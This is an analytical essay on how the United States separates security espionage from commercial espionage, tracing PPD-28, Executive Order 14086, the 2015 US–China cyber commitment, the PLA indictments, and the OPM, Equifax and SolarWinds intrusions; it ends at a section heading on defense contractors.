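# Defense contractors, dual-role firms and AI labs as targets under American espionage doctrine

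## The line the United States draws between security and commercial espionage

American officials distinguish between two kinds of state spying. Security espionage is meant to protect or advance a state's national security, and the United States practices it and expects it from others. Commercial espionage is meant to give companies a competitive advantage. American officials say their own agencies do not engage in it. They condemn governments that do, and in 2014 they began to prosecute foreign officers for it.

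No single document sets out this doctrine. It has to be inferred from presidential directives, a 2015 agreement with China, officials' statements and what American agencies do. Some official reactions fit it easily, as when officials in 2015 treated the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) as a fair intelligence success. Others fit less well. Officials protest when a foreign state takes weapon designs from a private defense contractor, even though those designs bear directly on national security. Firms that sell both to armies and to ordinary customers are harder still to classify. They now include AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some of these labs work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. How the doctrine applies to these cases depends a good deal on the exact wording of the rule, which differs from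 text to text.

### What American agencies may collect

The best-known statement of this line is in the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities*, usually called Presidential Policy Directive 28 or PPD-28, which President Barack Obama issued on January 17, 2014. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Section 1(c) allows agencies to collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets", but "only to protect the national security" of the United States or its partners and allies. Collecting such information to give American companies and business sectors a commercial "competitive advantage" is not an authorized purpose of intelligence work.

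The first sentence assumes that American agencies will sometimes take trade secrets from private foreign firms, and it states the permitted purpose. Only one motive is prohibited, so this is not a general ban on spying on companies. The last word, "commercially", may narrow even that prohibition. An American arms maker that receives the frequencies of a foreign radar so that it can build a jammer for the Air Force has arguably gained nothing commercially.

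A footnote narrows the ban further by excluding "certain economic purposes" from the meaning of "competitive advantage". Obama's examples were "identifying trade or sanctions violations" and identifying "government influence or direction". An agency could therefore read a foreign steelmaker's files to learn whether its government was directing it, even if American steelmakers later profited from a resulting tariff. The footnote introduces its examples with "such as", so other economic purposes may also qualify.

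President Joe Biden kept the rule in Executive Order 14086, issued on October 7, 2022. The wording is nearly the same, but the two sentences are in reverse order and "legitimate objective" replaces "authorized purpose". The order drops the footnote, and neither the paragraph nor the order's definitions explain what "competitive advantage" excludes. This omission probably changes little for sanctions, because the order elsewhere allows collection on sanctions evasion where it relates to another approved objective. The order has no similar provision for ordinary trade violations, so an agency that wanted to pursue them would have to argue from national security. The order takes its definition of that term from the 2009 order on classified information, where it covers national defense and foreign relations.

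Biden also listed twelve legitimate objectives and confined all signals intelligence to them; Obama had listed permitted uses only for data that agencies collect in bulk. Two of the twelve matter most for arms makers. The first objective is "understanding or assessing the capabilities, intentions, or activities" of a foreign government or military, among others, to protect the national security of the United States and its allies. On its face, this covers what any defense ministry would want to know about another country's forces. It also covers "an entity acting on behalf of or controlled by" such a government or military. A state-owned shipyard fits that description, and a private firm could fit it by working for an army.

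The fourth objective, "protecting against foreign military capabilities and activities", is shorter and sets no condition on who holds the information. If an American agency wants the design of a foreign missile so it can defeat the missile, the objective covers the search whether the file is held by a ministry, a state arsenal or a private company listed on a stock exchange. The president may add objectives, and the Director of National Intelligence must publish them unless the president decides that publication would endanger national security, so the public list may be incomplete.

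The government applies the rule through its intelligence priorities. The Director of National Intelligence drafts a framework of what the agencies should collect. Before it goes to the president, a civil liberties officer in the Director's office assesses whether each priority advances a legitimate objective and whether it is designed or expected to lead to prohibited collection. If the Director disagrees with the officer, the president receives both views. The agencies must then determine that each collection activity is necessary to advance one of the validated priorities. These checks take place before or during collection. Afterward, the main protection against a trade secret reaching an American firm is the prohibition itself, together with general rules on oversight and handling.

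Both texts govern only American signals intelligence. Obama limited his directive, unless a passage specified otherwise, to activities "conducted in order to collect communications or information about communications". Biden kept the same scope and let agency heads issue guidance on it, which may be classified. Neither text covers an American officer who recruits an engineer inside a foreign missile factory, or spies working for other governments. American officials describe the policy more broadly than the texts do. At a 2014 Brookings event, transcribed as *Tackling Emergency National Security Threats Through Law Enforcement*, John Carlin, then the assistant attorney general for national security, said that "we do not take information from other people's companies" to provide it to American ones. He cited the directive for this, although it covers only information taken through signals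 intelligence.

As of late 2026, the order is in force and most of the directive has been revoked. On the day he signed the order, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), which left in force only sections 3 and 6 of the directive and a classified annex. Section 3 requires officials to weigh the value of collection against the damage that exposure would do. Section 1(c) and its footnote have had no force since, though people still quote them.

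The order was still in effect in 2026. *Events and Press*, the news page of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), records a July 20 meeting between a board member and a European commissioner about the board's "continuing role under Executive Order 14086". The order also supports an arrangement that lets companies move personal data from the European Union to the United States. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the arrangement had more than 3,700 participants in November, with a French legislator's challenge still pending at the EU's highest court. Both sources concern the order's privacy safeguards and are relevant to the trade-secret rule only because it is part of the same order.

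In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published in June 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb objected that President Donald Trump can change the order at any moment and is not bound by it. The group was criticizing the review court that the order set up for privacy complaints, but the objection also applies to the rule on commercial espionage. If an American agency took a foreign company's trade secrets, the company could not sue under the order, which creates no enforceable right beyond the privacy complaints procedure.

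### The commitment with China, phrase by phrase

Washington's attempt to get another government to accept the distinction culminated on September 25, 2015, when President Xi Jinping of China visited Obama. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" if the theft was committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and other information that businesses keep confidential.

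Every phrase in the agreement leaves something out, and *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2017) points out that it has no legal force. The leaders of the G-20 economies nevertheless backed the same formula that November.

The term "cyber-enabled" limits the promise to hacking. Earlier in 2014 American prosecutors had convicted Walter Liew, an engineer who obtained DuPont's process for making a white pigment and passed it to a large Chinese state-owned company. Carlin told his Brookings audience that the hacking he was prosecuting differed from Liew's theft only in that the hackers worked from Shanghai. That difference is decisive under the 2015 text, because a government that gets the same formula by bribing an employee has not broken the promise.

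"Conduct or knowingly support" covers a state's own officers and anyone the state knowingly helps. It leaves out people who act on their own, and it gives a government a reason to avoid learning about thefts. In the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama reported Xi's remark that he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted that, and asked for an assurance that the Chinese state was not sponsoring the thefts and would help to enforce the law when it learned of them. A case two years later exposed the weakness of this wording, when the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, an ostensibly private Chinese cybersecurity firm. Goldsmith and Williams note that several analyses had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, and some of the alleged hacking came after the agreement.

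The phrase "intellectual property" defines the subject matter. Personnel files, diplomatic cables and war plans are not business information, so the text would not have covered the OPM theft even if the theft had come later. But a contractor's blueprint for a fighter aircraft is a trade secret as well as a military one, and this phrase does not exclude it.

In the agreement between the United States and China, only the phrase "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" could separate commercial espionage from security espionage. A state that steals a blueprint to learn how to shoot the aircraft down has a different intent. But intent is hard to prove, and states often have more than one. Goldsmith and Williams add that China defines national security very broadly. Xi has urged officials to include economic security, and China's National Security Law, adopted less than three months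 before the agreement, expressly does so. Under that definition, almost any interest of the Communist Party could qualify as a security objective. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the wording meant.

The doubt seems right, though the wide definition helps China less than one might expect, because the 2015 sentence contains no exception for national security. It depends on whether the thieves meant to give companies an advantage, and an official who helps a steelmaker because he thinks steel is vital to the nation still means to help the steelmaker. The definition would weaken a rule worded like the American one far more, because under that rule a security purpose makes collection lawful.

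The phrase "companies or commercial sectors" identifies who must stand to gain. It is wider than its American counterpart because it is not limited to companies from the country doing the stealing. It also does not distinguish private firms from state-owned ones. A state-owned aircraft maker that builds only for its country's air force is a company in ordinary English, but it is much less clear whether it has competitors or belongs to a commercial sector, and the two governments did not settle the question.

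At the White House news conference, each president gave a looser version. Obama spoke of theft "for commercial advantage". Xi said through his interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention intent. Taken literally, Xi's wording would forbid hacking a contractor for weapon designs whatever the motive. He was more likely summarizing the longer text, which both governments published.

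### The model case of condemned spying

The agreement grew partly out of a May 2014 case in which a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army for cyber espionage. These were the first charges of this type against state actors. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists six victims: Westinghouse, which builds nuclear power plants; American subsidiaries of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld; U.S. Steel; the metals firms Allegheny Technologies and Alcoa; and the United Steelworkers union.

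The government's case relies heavily on the timing of the thefts. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's specifications for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned enterprise over technology transfer. SolarWorld lost thousands of files on costs, cash flow and production, along with its lawyers' communications about trade litigation, at about the time the Commerce Department found that Chinese producers were selling solar products in the United States below fair value. The union's leaders lost e-mails about strategy in trade disputes with China. Alcoa received a spearphishing e-mail, a message that tricks its recipient into giving hackers access, about three weeks after the company announced a partnership with another Chinese state firm.

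For most of these thefts, the Justice Department's summary describes information that "would have been" useful to a Chinese competitor, but it does not trace a file from the army to a particular company. The closest it comes to a direct link is Huang Zhenyu's work. The unit allegedly assigned him to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including building a "secret" database of corporate intelligence on the iron and steel industries. These are allegations, and Carlin conceded that the government might never get the five men into custody.

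Carlin explained more fully than any other official why this spying crossed the line. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*, his remarks at the press conference on the charges, he accused the unit of having "targeted the U.S. private sector for commercial advantage". Three days later, at Brookings, he distinguished the case from intelligence work done "to figure out what another nation state is thinking", to conduct diplomacy or to plan for national security. The case concerned theft from private companies "for the benefit of other private companies" competing with them. He said that no country publicly defends such theft, and that China had denied the charges rather than justify the conduct. He argued that everyone would expect an indictment if a criminal gang had stolen the pipe designs, and that a thief in uniform should not get a "free pass".

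Benjamin Wittes of Brookings, Carlin's host, pointed out that the United States spies on companies too and defends this by its purpose. He asked why China, a manufacturing economy, could not define its national security to include the health of its companies, and whether the distinction was one "only the U.S. could love." Carlin did not really answer. He returned to the Westinghouse pipe, saying that a Chinese firm could have bought the design but its government stole it instead. That explains the harm to Westinghouse well, but not why Beijing should accept Washington's idea of what security includes.

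Carlin's reply shifts the argument from motive to who benefits. He said that to prosecute the theft of corporate secrets, investigators ask which competing business would want the information, and why at that moment. American officials may define commercial espionage by its purpose, but they prove that purpose largely by identifying the likely customer.

Two features of the case are hard to square with the rules for American agencies. Carlin called the beneficiaries "private companies" at one point and state-owned enterprises at others. When a Chinese state-owned steelmaker receives stolen files, American officials treat it as a company. When an American agency wants to read that steelmaker's files, the 2022 order allows it to treat the firm as an entity under a foreign government's control. The two rules are consistent, since one concerns who receives stolen files and the other whose files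 are taken, but a Chinese official could fairly complain that the firm's label depends on which country is spying. The files on trade disputes raise a similar difficulty, because PPD-28, then in force, expressly allowed American agencies to spy on foreign firms to identify trade violations. On the prosecutors' account, the Chinese case differs because the material would have directly helped a competitor or an adversary in litigation.

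### Limits on agencies, norms for states, and criminal law

Arguments about espionage often confuse three sets of rules, under which the same theft can be treated differently. Executive Order 14086 limits American agencies. The Obama–Xi commitment is a norm that Washington urges other states to follow. The third set is federal criminal law, which includes the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on hacking.

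If Chinese naval intelligence hacked an American shipbuilder and stole a submarine's plans solely to find submarines of that class at sea, the executive order would not apply. The theft probably would not violate the 2015 commitment either, because it was not meant to give a company an advantage. But the officers would have committed crimes under American law. Carlin said at Brookings that one element of the economic espionage charge is that the theft is "for the benefit of another nation". Better coastal defense benefits a nation, and the act has no exemption for theft that serves a country's security. He added that the separate charge of trade secret theft does not require prosecutors to show that the secret was meant for a particular foreign company.

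The 2014 charges show how loosely criminal law follows the doctrine. According to the Justice Department, eight of the thirty-one counts alleged unauthorized access "for the purpose of commercial advantage and private financial gain". Another fourteen alleged sending code or commands to damage computers, which is a crime regardless of who benefits. In a later case, the department charged three officers of China's Hainan State Security Department with running hackers through a front company. The indictment alleges that much of the stolen data would give a "commercial and strategic advantage" to the Chinese government as well as to state-owned companies and commercial sectors, and prosecutors did not need to separate the commercial advantage from the strategic one.

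The doctrine reaches the courts mainly through the cases prosecutors choose to bring. Wittes described an unwritten understanding that when investigators trace an intrusion to a foreign intelligence service spying on the government, they are "supposed to leave that alone". Carlin did not dispute that governments spy on each other, and he agreed that prosecution is always a choice. An indictment alone is therefore weak evidence that Washington regards a theft as commercial espionage, and the reasons officials give for the indictment are better evidence.

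### Four tests

Officials give four kinds of reasons for classifying a theft as security or commercial espionage, and they mix them freely. The purpose test classifies a theft by why the state wanted the material, the recipient test by who gets it afterwards, the target test by whom the spies robbed, and the content test by what they took.

Every statement of the American position uses a test of purpose, but tests of recipient, content and target keep appearing beside it. A 2015 analysis in The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, described the whole distinction as one of end use, depending on whether the stolen information goes into civilian commerce or into the national security sector, in which it included the defense industry. This is close to a recipient test. Carlin relied on content when he said that Liew's white pigment had no national security implication and simply brought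 a profit. So did the prosecutors in the Boyusec case, who stressed that the stolen satellite-navigation technology "had no military applications". Goldsmith and Williams observe that the Boyusec indictment also specified the commercial sectors each victim served, which is an argument based on the target.

| Text | Purpose | Recipient | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-28, section 1(c) (revoked) | Decides the matter | American companies, as intended beneficiaries | Private firms open to collection | Commercial information and trade secrets |
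| Executive Order 14086 | Decides the matter | American companies, as intended beneficiaries | Private firms open to collection; state-controlled entities named | Commercial information and trade secrets |
| Obama–Xi commitment | Intent to give a competitive advantage | Companies or commercial sectors, as intended beneficiaries | Not used | Intellectual property and business information |
| 2014 indictment, with Carlin's defense of it | Commercial advantage | Chinese competitors, including state-owned ones | Private firms and a union | Designs, costs, legal and trade strategy |
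| Economic Espionage Act | A security motive is no defense | Benefit to a foreign nation is enough for economic espionage | Not used | Trade secrets |

In the 2014 case all four tests gave the same result, which is why it made such a good first prosecution. They give different results when a foreign army hacks a private contractor for a missile design and hands it to a state-owned manufacturer that also exports missiles. The content is military, but the victim is a private company. The recipient is an arms maker with customers abroad, and the purpose may be to arm the country's own forces, to win export orders, or both.

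## What it means to call a target legitimate: the OPM breach and later cases

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency. In 2015 it also ran the background checks that most departments relied on for security clearances, and that summer it disclosed that intruders had copied two sets of its files. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, one set held personnel records on about 4.2 million current and former employees, including their Social Security numbers, addresses and job assignments. The other held background investigation records on 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. The remaining 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and live-in partners. Many people appear in both sets, so the total is about 22.1 million.

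The background files revealed far more than the personnel records. Anyone who applies for a clearance must list past homes, schools and jobs, name relatives and acquaintances, and disclose medical, criminal and financial history. Some of the stolen files also contained investigators' findings from interviews. About 5.6 million included fingerprints, roughly five times OPM's first estimate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) describes how a foreign spy service could use the stolen data. The files could help it work out who does what in the American government and whom to approach. It could also put pressure on officials using the files' records of their personal weaknesses and relatives abroad. Fingerprints, which can't be changed, could expose an officer working under a false identity. Personal details also make fraudulent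 e-mails more convincing, which can lead to further thefts. By July 2015 none of the data had turned up for sale on criminal markets, which suggested that the thieves were spies.

The government treated the breach as ordinary identity theft, spending nearly $330 million on three years of credit monitoring and related services. FBI Director James Comey thought this addressed the wrong risk, and in Nextgov's *Intelligence Chief* (2015) he compares it to buying people flood insurance when their neighborhood has just burned down.

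### Hayden and Clapper on the theft

Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, was among the first to say that China had done nothing shameful in the OPM breach. Wittes (2015), in *Michael Hayden*, quoted him on June 17 as saying that if he could have obtained the equivalent Chinese records while running either agency, "I would not have thought twice", and that he would not have asked permission. Hayden said the shame belonged to the Americans who had failed to protect the files. Elsewhere, the defense technology site C4ISRNET reported, he called the breach "legitimate state espionage" because one government had gone after another for information that could contribute to its national security. That reason combines a target (a government) with a purpose (security). The OPM breach satisfied both, so Hayden did not need to say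 which mattered more.

Hayden no longer held office, so his remarks did not commit the government to anything. James Clapper, the serving Director of National Intelligence, said much the same on June 25 at GEOINT, an annual intelligence conference. Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach* reports that he was the first administration official to name China publicly and that he told the audience "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He said of American agencies given the same opportunity, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a minute."

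The remark came in a question-and-answer session, but other officials' behavior was consistent with it. Kohne and Turetsky (2015), in *OPM and Where The Lines Are*, noticed that Vice President Joe Biden and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew both criticized Chinese hacking that week, and that both seemed to mean the theft of commercial secrets from companies. They considered whether the administration simply did not want to blame China for OPM in public, but thought Clapper's willingness to name China suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

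On September 10 Clapper repeated the view to the House Intelligence Committee in more careful language. He said the intruders had only stolen data and had not destroyed or manipulated any, which made the breach "a passive intelligence collection activity", "just as we do". Unlike his June remark about what American agencies would do, this one described what they already did, although he did not say they had ever taken a comparable set of records. He also wished people would stop calling the breach an attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intel officials*.

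His fullest answers came on September 29, four days after the agreement between Obama and Xi, at a hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016). Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the OPM breach, if a state was behind it, belonged in the category of espionage. "Yes," said Clapper. The theft was "egregious", but he would not necessarily call it an attack; it was a form of theft or espionage. He added that he did not believe the two countries had agreed "to stop spying on each other". (His warning at the same hearing about people in glass houses, which appalled Senator John McCain, came in an exchange that had begun with stolen fighter designs.)

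Later in the hearing Senator Martin Heinrich asked which kinds of government information-gathering are legitimate. Clapper replied that neither side had observed red lines on spying during the Cold War. He said there were none yet in cyberspace either, "certainly on collecting information", and he classed the OPM breach as information collection.

### Reciprocity and its limits

Hayden and Clapper both applied a principle of reciprocity, under which foreign spies may fairly go after something if American spies would go after the foreign equivalent, given the chance. To call a target legitimate in this sense is mostly to admit what one's own side would do. Both men made this admission against their interest, when denouncing Beijing would have been more comfortable, so their remarks are better evidence of American attitudes than most official statements.

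Reciprocity supports the purpose test but does not replace it. An official who believes his agencies obey PPD-28's ban on spying to help American companies can accept China's theft from OPM and condemn its theft from Westinghouse without hypocrisy, because he holds China to the same standard as his own agencies.

But reciprocity cannot establish that standard on its own. A government that stole files for its steelmakers, and expected every other government to do the same, would also be acting reciprocally. American officials can use the principle to judge when they have no right to complain. To show that China should stop helping its companies in this way, they need another argument, such as Carlin's about the harm to Westinghouse, or a promise like the one Xi made in 2015. Outsiders also cannot easily check what the agencies would do with an opportunity they may never have had.

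None of these officials suggested that the theft was lawful. In written answers printed with the September 29 hearing, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work said that espionage violates Title 18, the federal criminal code, and that he would count espionage by computer as a cybercrime too. When Hayden said that he would not have asked permission, he must have meant permission from Washington, since Chinese law would hardly have allowed the theft. Governments that spy on others still outlaw spying on themselves, and an officer who goes after a legitimate target accepts the risk of arrest. Heinrich reminded the witnesses that a foreign agent caught stealing personnel files would traditionally have been expelled if he was a diplomat and jailed if he was not.

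Washington has usually not brought criminal charges over intrusions carried out for national security purposes. The Congressional Research Service explained that the United States regards counterintelligence as the proper response to such intrusions, and criminal justice as the proper response to commercial ones. It therefore thought criminal charges over the OPM breach unlikely.

Hayden and Clapper accepted the theft but still considered it serious. Hayden called it "a tremendously big deal". Clapper told the senators that the consequences for intelligence officers could be very serious and would last for years. *Intelligence chief* (Dilanian, 2015) reported that he was deeply worried that someone would use the data to expose or blackmail them. These views are compatible with accepting the theft, because the files were worth stealing precisely because their loss would hurt. If targets became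 less legitimate as they became more valuable, most intelligence work would be ruled out.

People most often misread Clapper's remarks as meaning that the United States should tolerate such operations. In the same GEOINT session in which he saluted the Chinese, he complained that such thefts would go on until there was "some kind of penalty" for them. *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), his written statement for the House hearing, blamed the muted response of most victims for creating a permissive environment. As of the hearing, the administration had taken no action over OPM. Clapper evidently saw no contradiction in respecting the operation and wanting to deter the next one. A country can penalize spying without claiming that the spies broke a rule, much as it can jail a spy whose skill it respects.

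When officials call a target legitimate, they give up the claim that the other side has broken a norm, and they lose the standing to demand a promise that it will stop. Senator Mike Rounds asked in writing whether China had made any commitment to stop stealing Americans' personal data, and Work answered that it had not. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security strategist at the cybersecurity company FireEye, told C4ISRNET that it was awkward for officials even to name China, since they would then have to do nothing "because it's OK by our norms."

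Clapper's acceptance depended on the intruders having only collected information. He might have judged the breach quite differently if they had deleted or altered files. The Congressional Research Service noted a view that they could have changed personnel files or invented new ones without detection, though it knew of no evidence that they had. Clapper still called the operation passive, because he judged it by what the intruders did rather than what they could have done. This distinction became important six years later, when the White House objected to a Russian operation partly because of what it might have made possible.

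### Officials who took a harder line

Work, who sat beside Clapper on September 29, sounded much less forgiving, though their positions were closer than their tones. He told the senators that recent intrusions into OPM, Sony and the networks of the Joint Staff, carried out by three separate state actors, were "not just espionage of convenience, but a threat to our national security". He needed a phrase that covered more than spying because North Korea had sabotaged Sony, wrecking many of the company's computers, but he still acknowledged that there was espionage. In his written answers he noted that the intelligence agencies had characterized the OPM theft as a form of cyber espionage, and he expected foreign services to keep going after such data.

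Work was tougher about consequences. When Senator Dan Sullivan asked what the United States should do about "another OPM kind of activity", he said that the Pentagon would recommend "a very vigorous response", which might include sanctions, retaliation or both. He disagreed with tolerating such breaches, but he never said that American agencies would have left the equivalent Chinese files alone.

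Some members of Congress objected to Clapper's wording. Representative Chris Stewart of Utah told him that saying the breach was not an attack seemed "to minimize the gravity of this event", and that many members saw the breach as more than data mining. The complaint about tone is fair, but Clapper's distinction concerned the type of operation, not its seriousness.

Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, suggested in his reply to Heinrich that spying might be acceptable "at some level" but cross a line beyond "some magic threshold". He wondered whether that might be 10 million records or 20 million, and admitted that the government was still working through the question. Work wrote afterward that policymakers would consider the scope and scale of an act important. If Rogers's threshold exists, a state could be entitled to take any one of the OPM files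 and still do wrong by taking all of them. Clapper and Hayden had mentioned no such threshold. They were talking about the whole haul, and its size seems to have been part of what impressed them.

In 2020 Attorney General William Barr spoke of the OPM breach in a very different tone. That February the Justice Department charged four members of the People's Liberation Army with hacking Equifax, a private credit-reporting agency, and stealing personal data on nearly 150 million Americans. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr placed the theft in a series of Chinese "illegal acquisitions of sensitive personal data" that included the hotel chain Marriott, the health insurer Anthem and OPM. He conceded that "traditional military and intelligence activity is a separate sphere of conduct", which domestic criminal law should generally leave alone. He considered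 Equifax an exception because the hackers had indiscriminately stolen a vast amount of civilians' data. The United States collects information too, he said, but "we do not indiscriminately violate the privacy of ordinary civilians."

Barr applies reciprocity in reverse, arguing that the theft is out of bounds because Americans would not do it. Whether that is true depends heavily on the word "indiscriminately". PPD-28, still in force when he spoke, had rules for signals intelligence that American agencies collect in bulk, and those rules would be pointless if the agencies collected only on chosen individuals. Barr could reply that the directive restricted what agencies might do with the data, and that copying half a country's credit records is a different matter. He did not make this argument, and his unsupported assertion carries less weight than Clapper's admission because it did not hurt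 his own position.

His strongest words also applied to Equifax alone. The theft he said "cannot be countenanced" was the one that "occurred here". He listed OPM among illegal acquisitions, but that is consistent with everything Hayden and Clapper had said, since espionage is illegal. The charge of indiscriminate theft would fit OPM much less well. Most of the people in its files had applied for federal posts or clearances, and a foreign spy service has an obvious interest in them as a group. Taking the records of the 1.8 million partners and others is harder to justify on that ground, though a spy hoping to pressure an official would want to know about the official's family.

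### The same records in private hands

Private companies conducted many of the interviews for OPM's background checks and held much of the resulting material. Intruders breached two of these companies before the OPM thefts became known. USIS, then the largest of the contractors, announced in August 2014 that someone had broken into its network and that the break-in looked like the work of a state. The intruders may have reached files on at least 25,000 employees of the Department of Homeland Security. OPM ended its contracts with USIS soon afterward. KeyPoint Government Solutions, a competitor that took over much of the work, was breached next, and in December 2014 OPM warned more than 48,000 federal employees that the breach might have exposed their information.

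These cases separate two ideas that Hayden had combined, the identity of the victim and the contents of the records. He spoke of one government going after another, but he also called "those records" a legitimate target, the phrase Wittes took for his headline. A clearance file is equally useful to a Chinese recruiter whether it comes from a federal server or a contractor's. If American officials cared mainly about who was robbed, they would treat the theft from USIS as an offense against private enterprise and the theft from OPM as legitimate espionage, even where both involved the same form filled in by the same person.

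Hayden and Clapper did not discuss the contractors in these remarks, but the OPM breach offers a clue to their view. The intruders reportedly got in through a private company, KeyPoint, using the log-in credentials of an employee who worked on OPM's systems. Clapper probably knew this when he saluted the operation, since witnesses had already discussed the credentials at a congressional hearing. This is only weak evidence, because the credentials were a means of entry, and how the intruders got in does not settle what they were entitled to take.

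Work's written answers are more direct. Senator Rounds had asked about OPM and about Anthem, an insurer that lost information on nearly 80 million Americans. Work wrote that the intelligence agencies had characterized both as a form of "cyber espionage". Anthem was a commercial company with no role in vetting officials, so it was much further from government than USIS or KeyPoint. If private ownership did not exclude Anthem's records from the espionage category, it is hard to see why it would have excluded a contractor's clearance files.

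The rules for American agencies lead to the same conclusion. If China hired a private firm to vet its officials, an NSA analyst could cite a national security purpose for collecting the firm's files. Under the 2022 order, he could probably also describe the firm as an entity acting on behalf of a foreign government. He would not be collecting the files to help an American background-check company win business. By the same rules, USIS and KeyPoint were legitimate targets for China, at least for their clearance files.

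That qualification matters because a company also has property of its own. Had the intruders taken KeyPoint's pricing or software and passed it to a Chinese competitor, the doctrine would have treated that part of the theft as commercial. Prosecutors used this distinction in the Equifax case. The U.S. Department of Justice charged the four officers with stealing personal information and trade secrets, which it identified as Equifax's data compilations and database designs. Yet the government's top counterintelligence official, Bill Evanina, told reporters to think of the case "as a counterintelligence issue, not a cyber issue", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Barr said that stolen personal data could help China build both artificial intelligence tools and "intelligence targeting packages". The government thus treated the same intrusion as both espionage and an economic crime.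 The economic charge is much easier to sustain when the victim is a private company, because its databases can be trade secrets even when the spies want only the personal data in them.

### SolarWinds and the objection from scale

In April 2021 the United States sanctioned Russia for an operation that had targeted federal departments and that Washington itself called espionage. Officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, so that customers installed the code themselves. Compromising a supplier to reach its customers is called a supply-chain attack. FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021) reports that the Russians breached nine federal networks, and describes the sanctions as the first formal retaliation the United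 States had announced since discovering the breaches.

The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists the measures. The government formally named the SVR as the culprit, expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission, and sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking. It also restricted American banks' dealings in Russian government debt. The package also responded to election interference and the occupation of Crimea, so no one can say exactly how much of the penalty was for SolarWinds. But the White House cited SolarWinds by name when it explained the sanctions on the six companies.

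The American response to SolarWinds looks like a retreat from Clapper's position. The Biden administration imposed sanctions over what it called a "cyber espionage campaign", without alleging that Russia had stolen anything for its companies. The law firm Steptoe reported significant controversy over responding this way to what many people would consider traditional foreign intelligence work. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, read the response as an attempt to change the rules, titling its article *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack, Seeks to Establish New Norms*.

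The White House gave three grounds for its objection. The first was the operation's scope, which it called a concern for national security and public safety. The SVR could spy on or "potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems around the world. The second was the danger of sabotage, implied by the words "potentially disrupt." The third was the "undue burden" on the victims, who were mostly private and had to pay for an unusually expensive cleanup.

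The potential for disruption, taken alone, would rule out too many operations. An intruder with enough access to copy a network's files can often damage the network as well, and by some accounts the OPM intruders could have falsified records. By that standard, Clapper should have condemned the OPM breach, and American agencies would have to give up much of their own work. The argument is stronger when combined with scale. A spy who could sabotage thousands of organizations at once poses more than the familiar risk of sabotage at one ministry, because he might cause a disaster by mistake or lose control of his access to someone more reckless.

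Scale alone is an uncertain guide, because Rogers and the White House measured it differently. Rogers was thinking of how many people's records one service may take. The White House was counting the computer systems that the SVR could have entered, which is not necessarily the number it searched. OPM was enormous by Rogers's measure but small by the White House's, because the intruders were inside one agency and went after that agency's own files. Washington could therefore accept OPM and punish SolarWinds on the ground of scale without contradicting itself, provided that scale meant the number of bystanders affected and not the amount of information taken.

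The burden on private victims is the most distinctive of the three grounds. After the OPM breach, the government that had lost the files paid for the credit monitoring. After SolarWinds, thousands of organizations that may have held nothing of interest to Russian intelligence had to find out whether spies had entered their systems and remove anything left behind, even though the operation was aimed at others. A similar complaint can be made whenever spies reach their targets through a supplier that the public also depends on, as Chinese hackers did in the Salt Typhoon campaign against telephone companies.

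The White House's objections leave federal departments as legitimate as targets as they were in 2015. It complained about how the Russians had gained access and who else they had endangered, but did not say that the SVR had no business reading American officials' e-mail. The laws of war draw roughly the same distinction when they let an army attack a military target but forbid it to destroy the surrounding town. If the objections narrow anything, they narrow the permitted methods. The White House would have very little to object to, on any of the three grounds, if an intruder entered one department through that department's own network and copied files without touching anything else.

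Even as a rule about methods, it was incomplete. Officials did not say how many exposed systems would be too many, or whether the number mattered more than the use of a trusted supplier. More importantly, they did not say that American agencies refrain from operations of this breadth. Barr had at least claimed such restraint when he condemned the Equifax theft. Without a similar claim from American officials, other governments had little reason to see the sanctions as enforcing a common norm. They could instead see them as the vigorous response to a painful loss that Work had promised in 2015.

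The penalties fit either reading. Heinrich had called expelling diplomats the proportionate response to an old-fashioned spy, and expulsion implies no special wrongdoing. The sanctions on the six technology companies went further. The White House said their support for the Russian services ranged from "providing expertise to developing tools and infrastructure". Washington was treating private companies as answerable for the work of the intelligence agencies they served, and that position is hard to limit to Russian companies.

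## Theft from defense contractors: what exactly is being condemned

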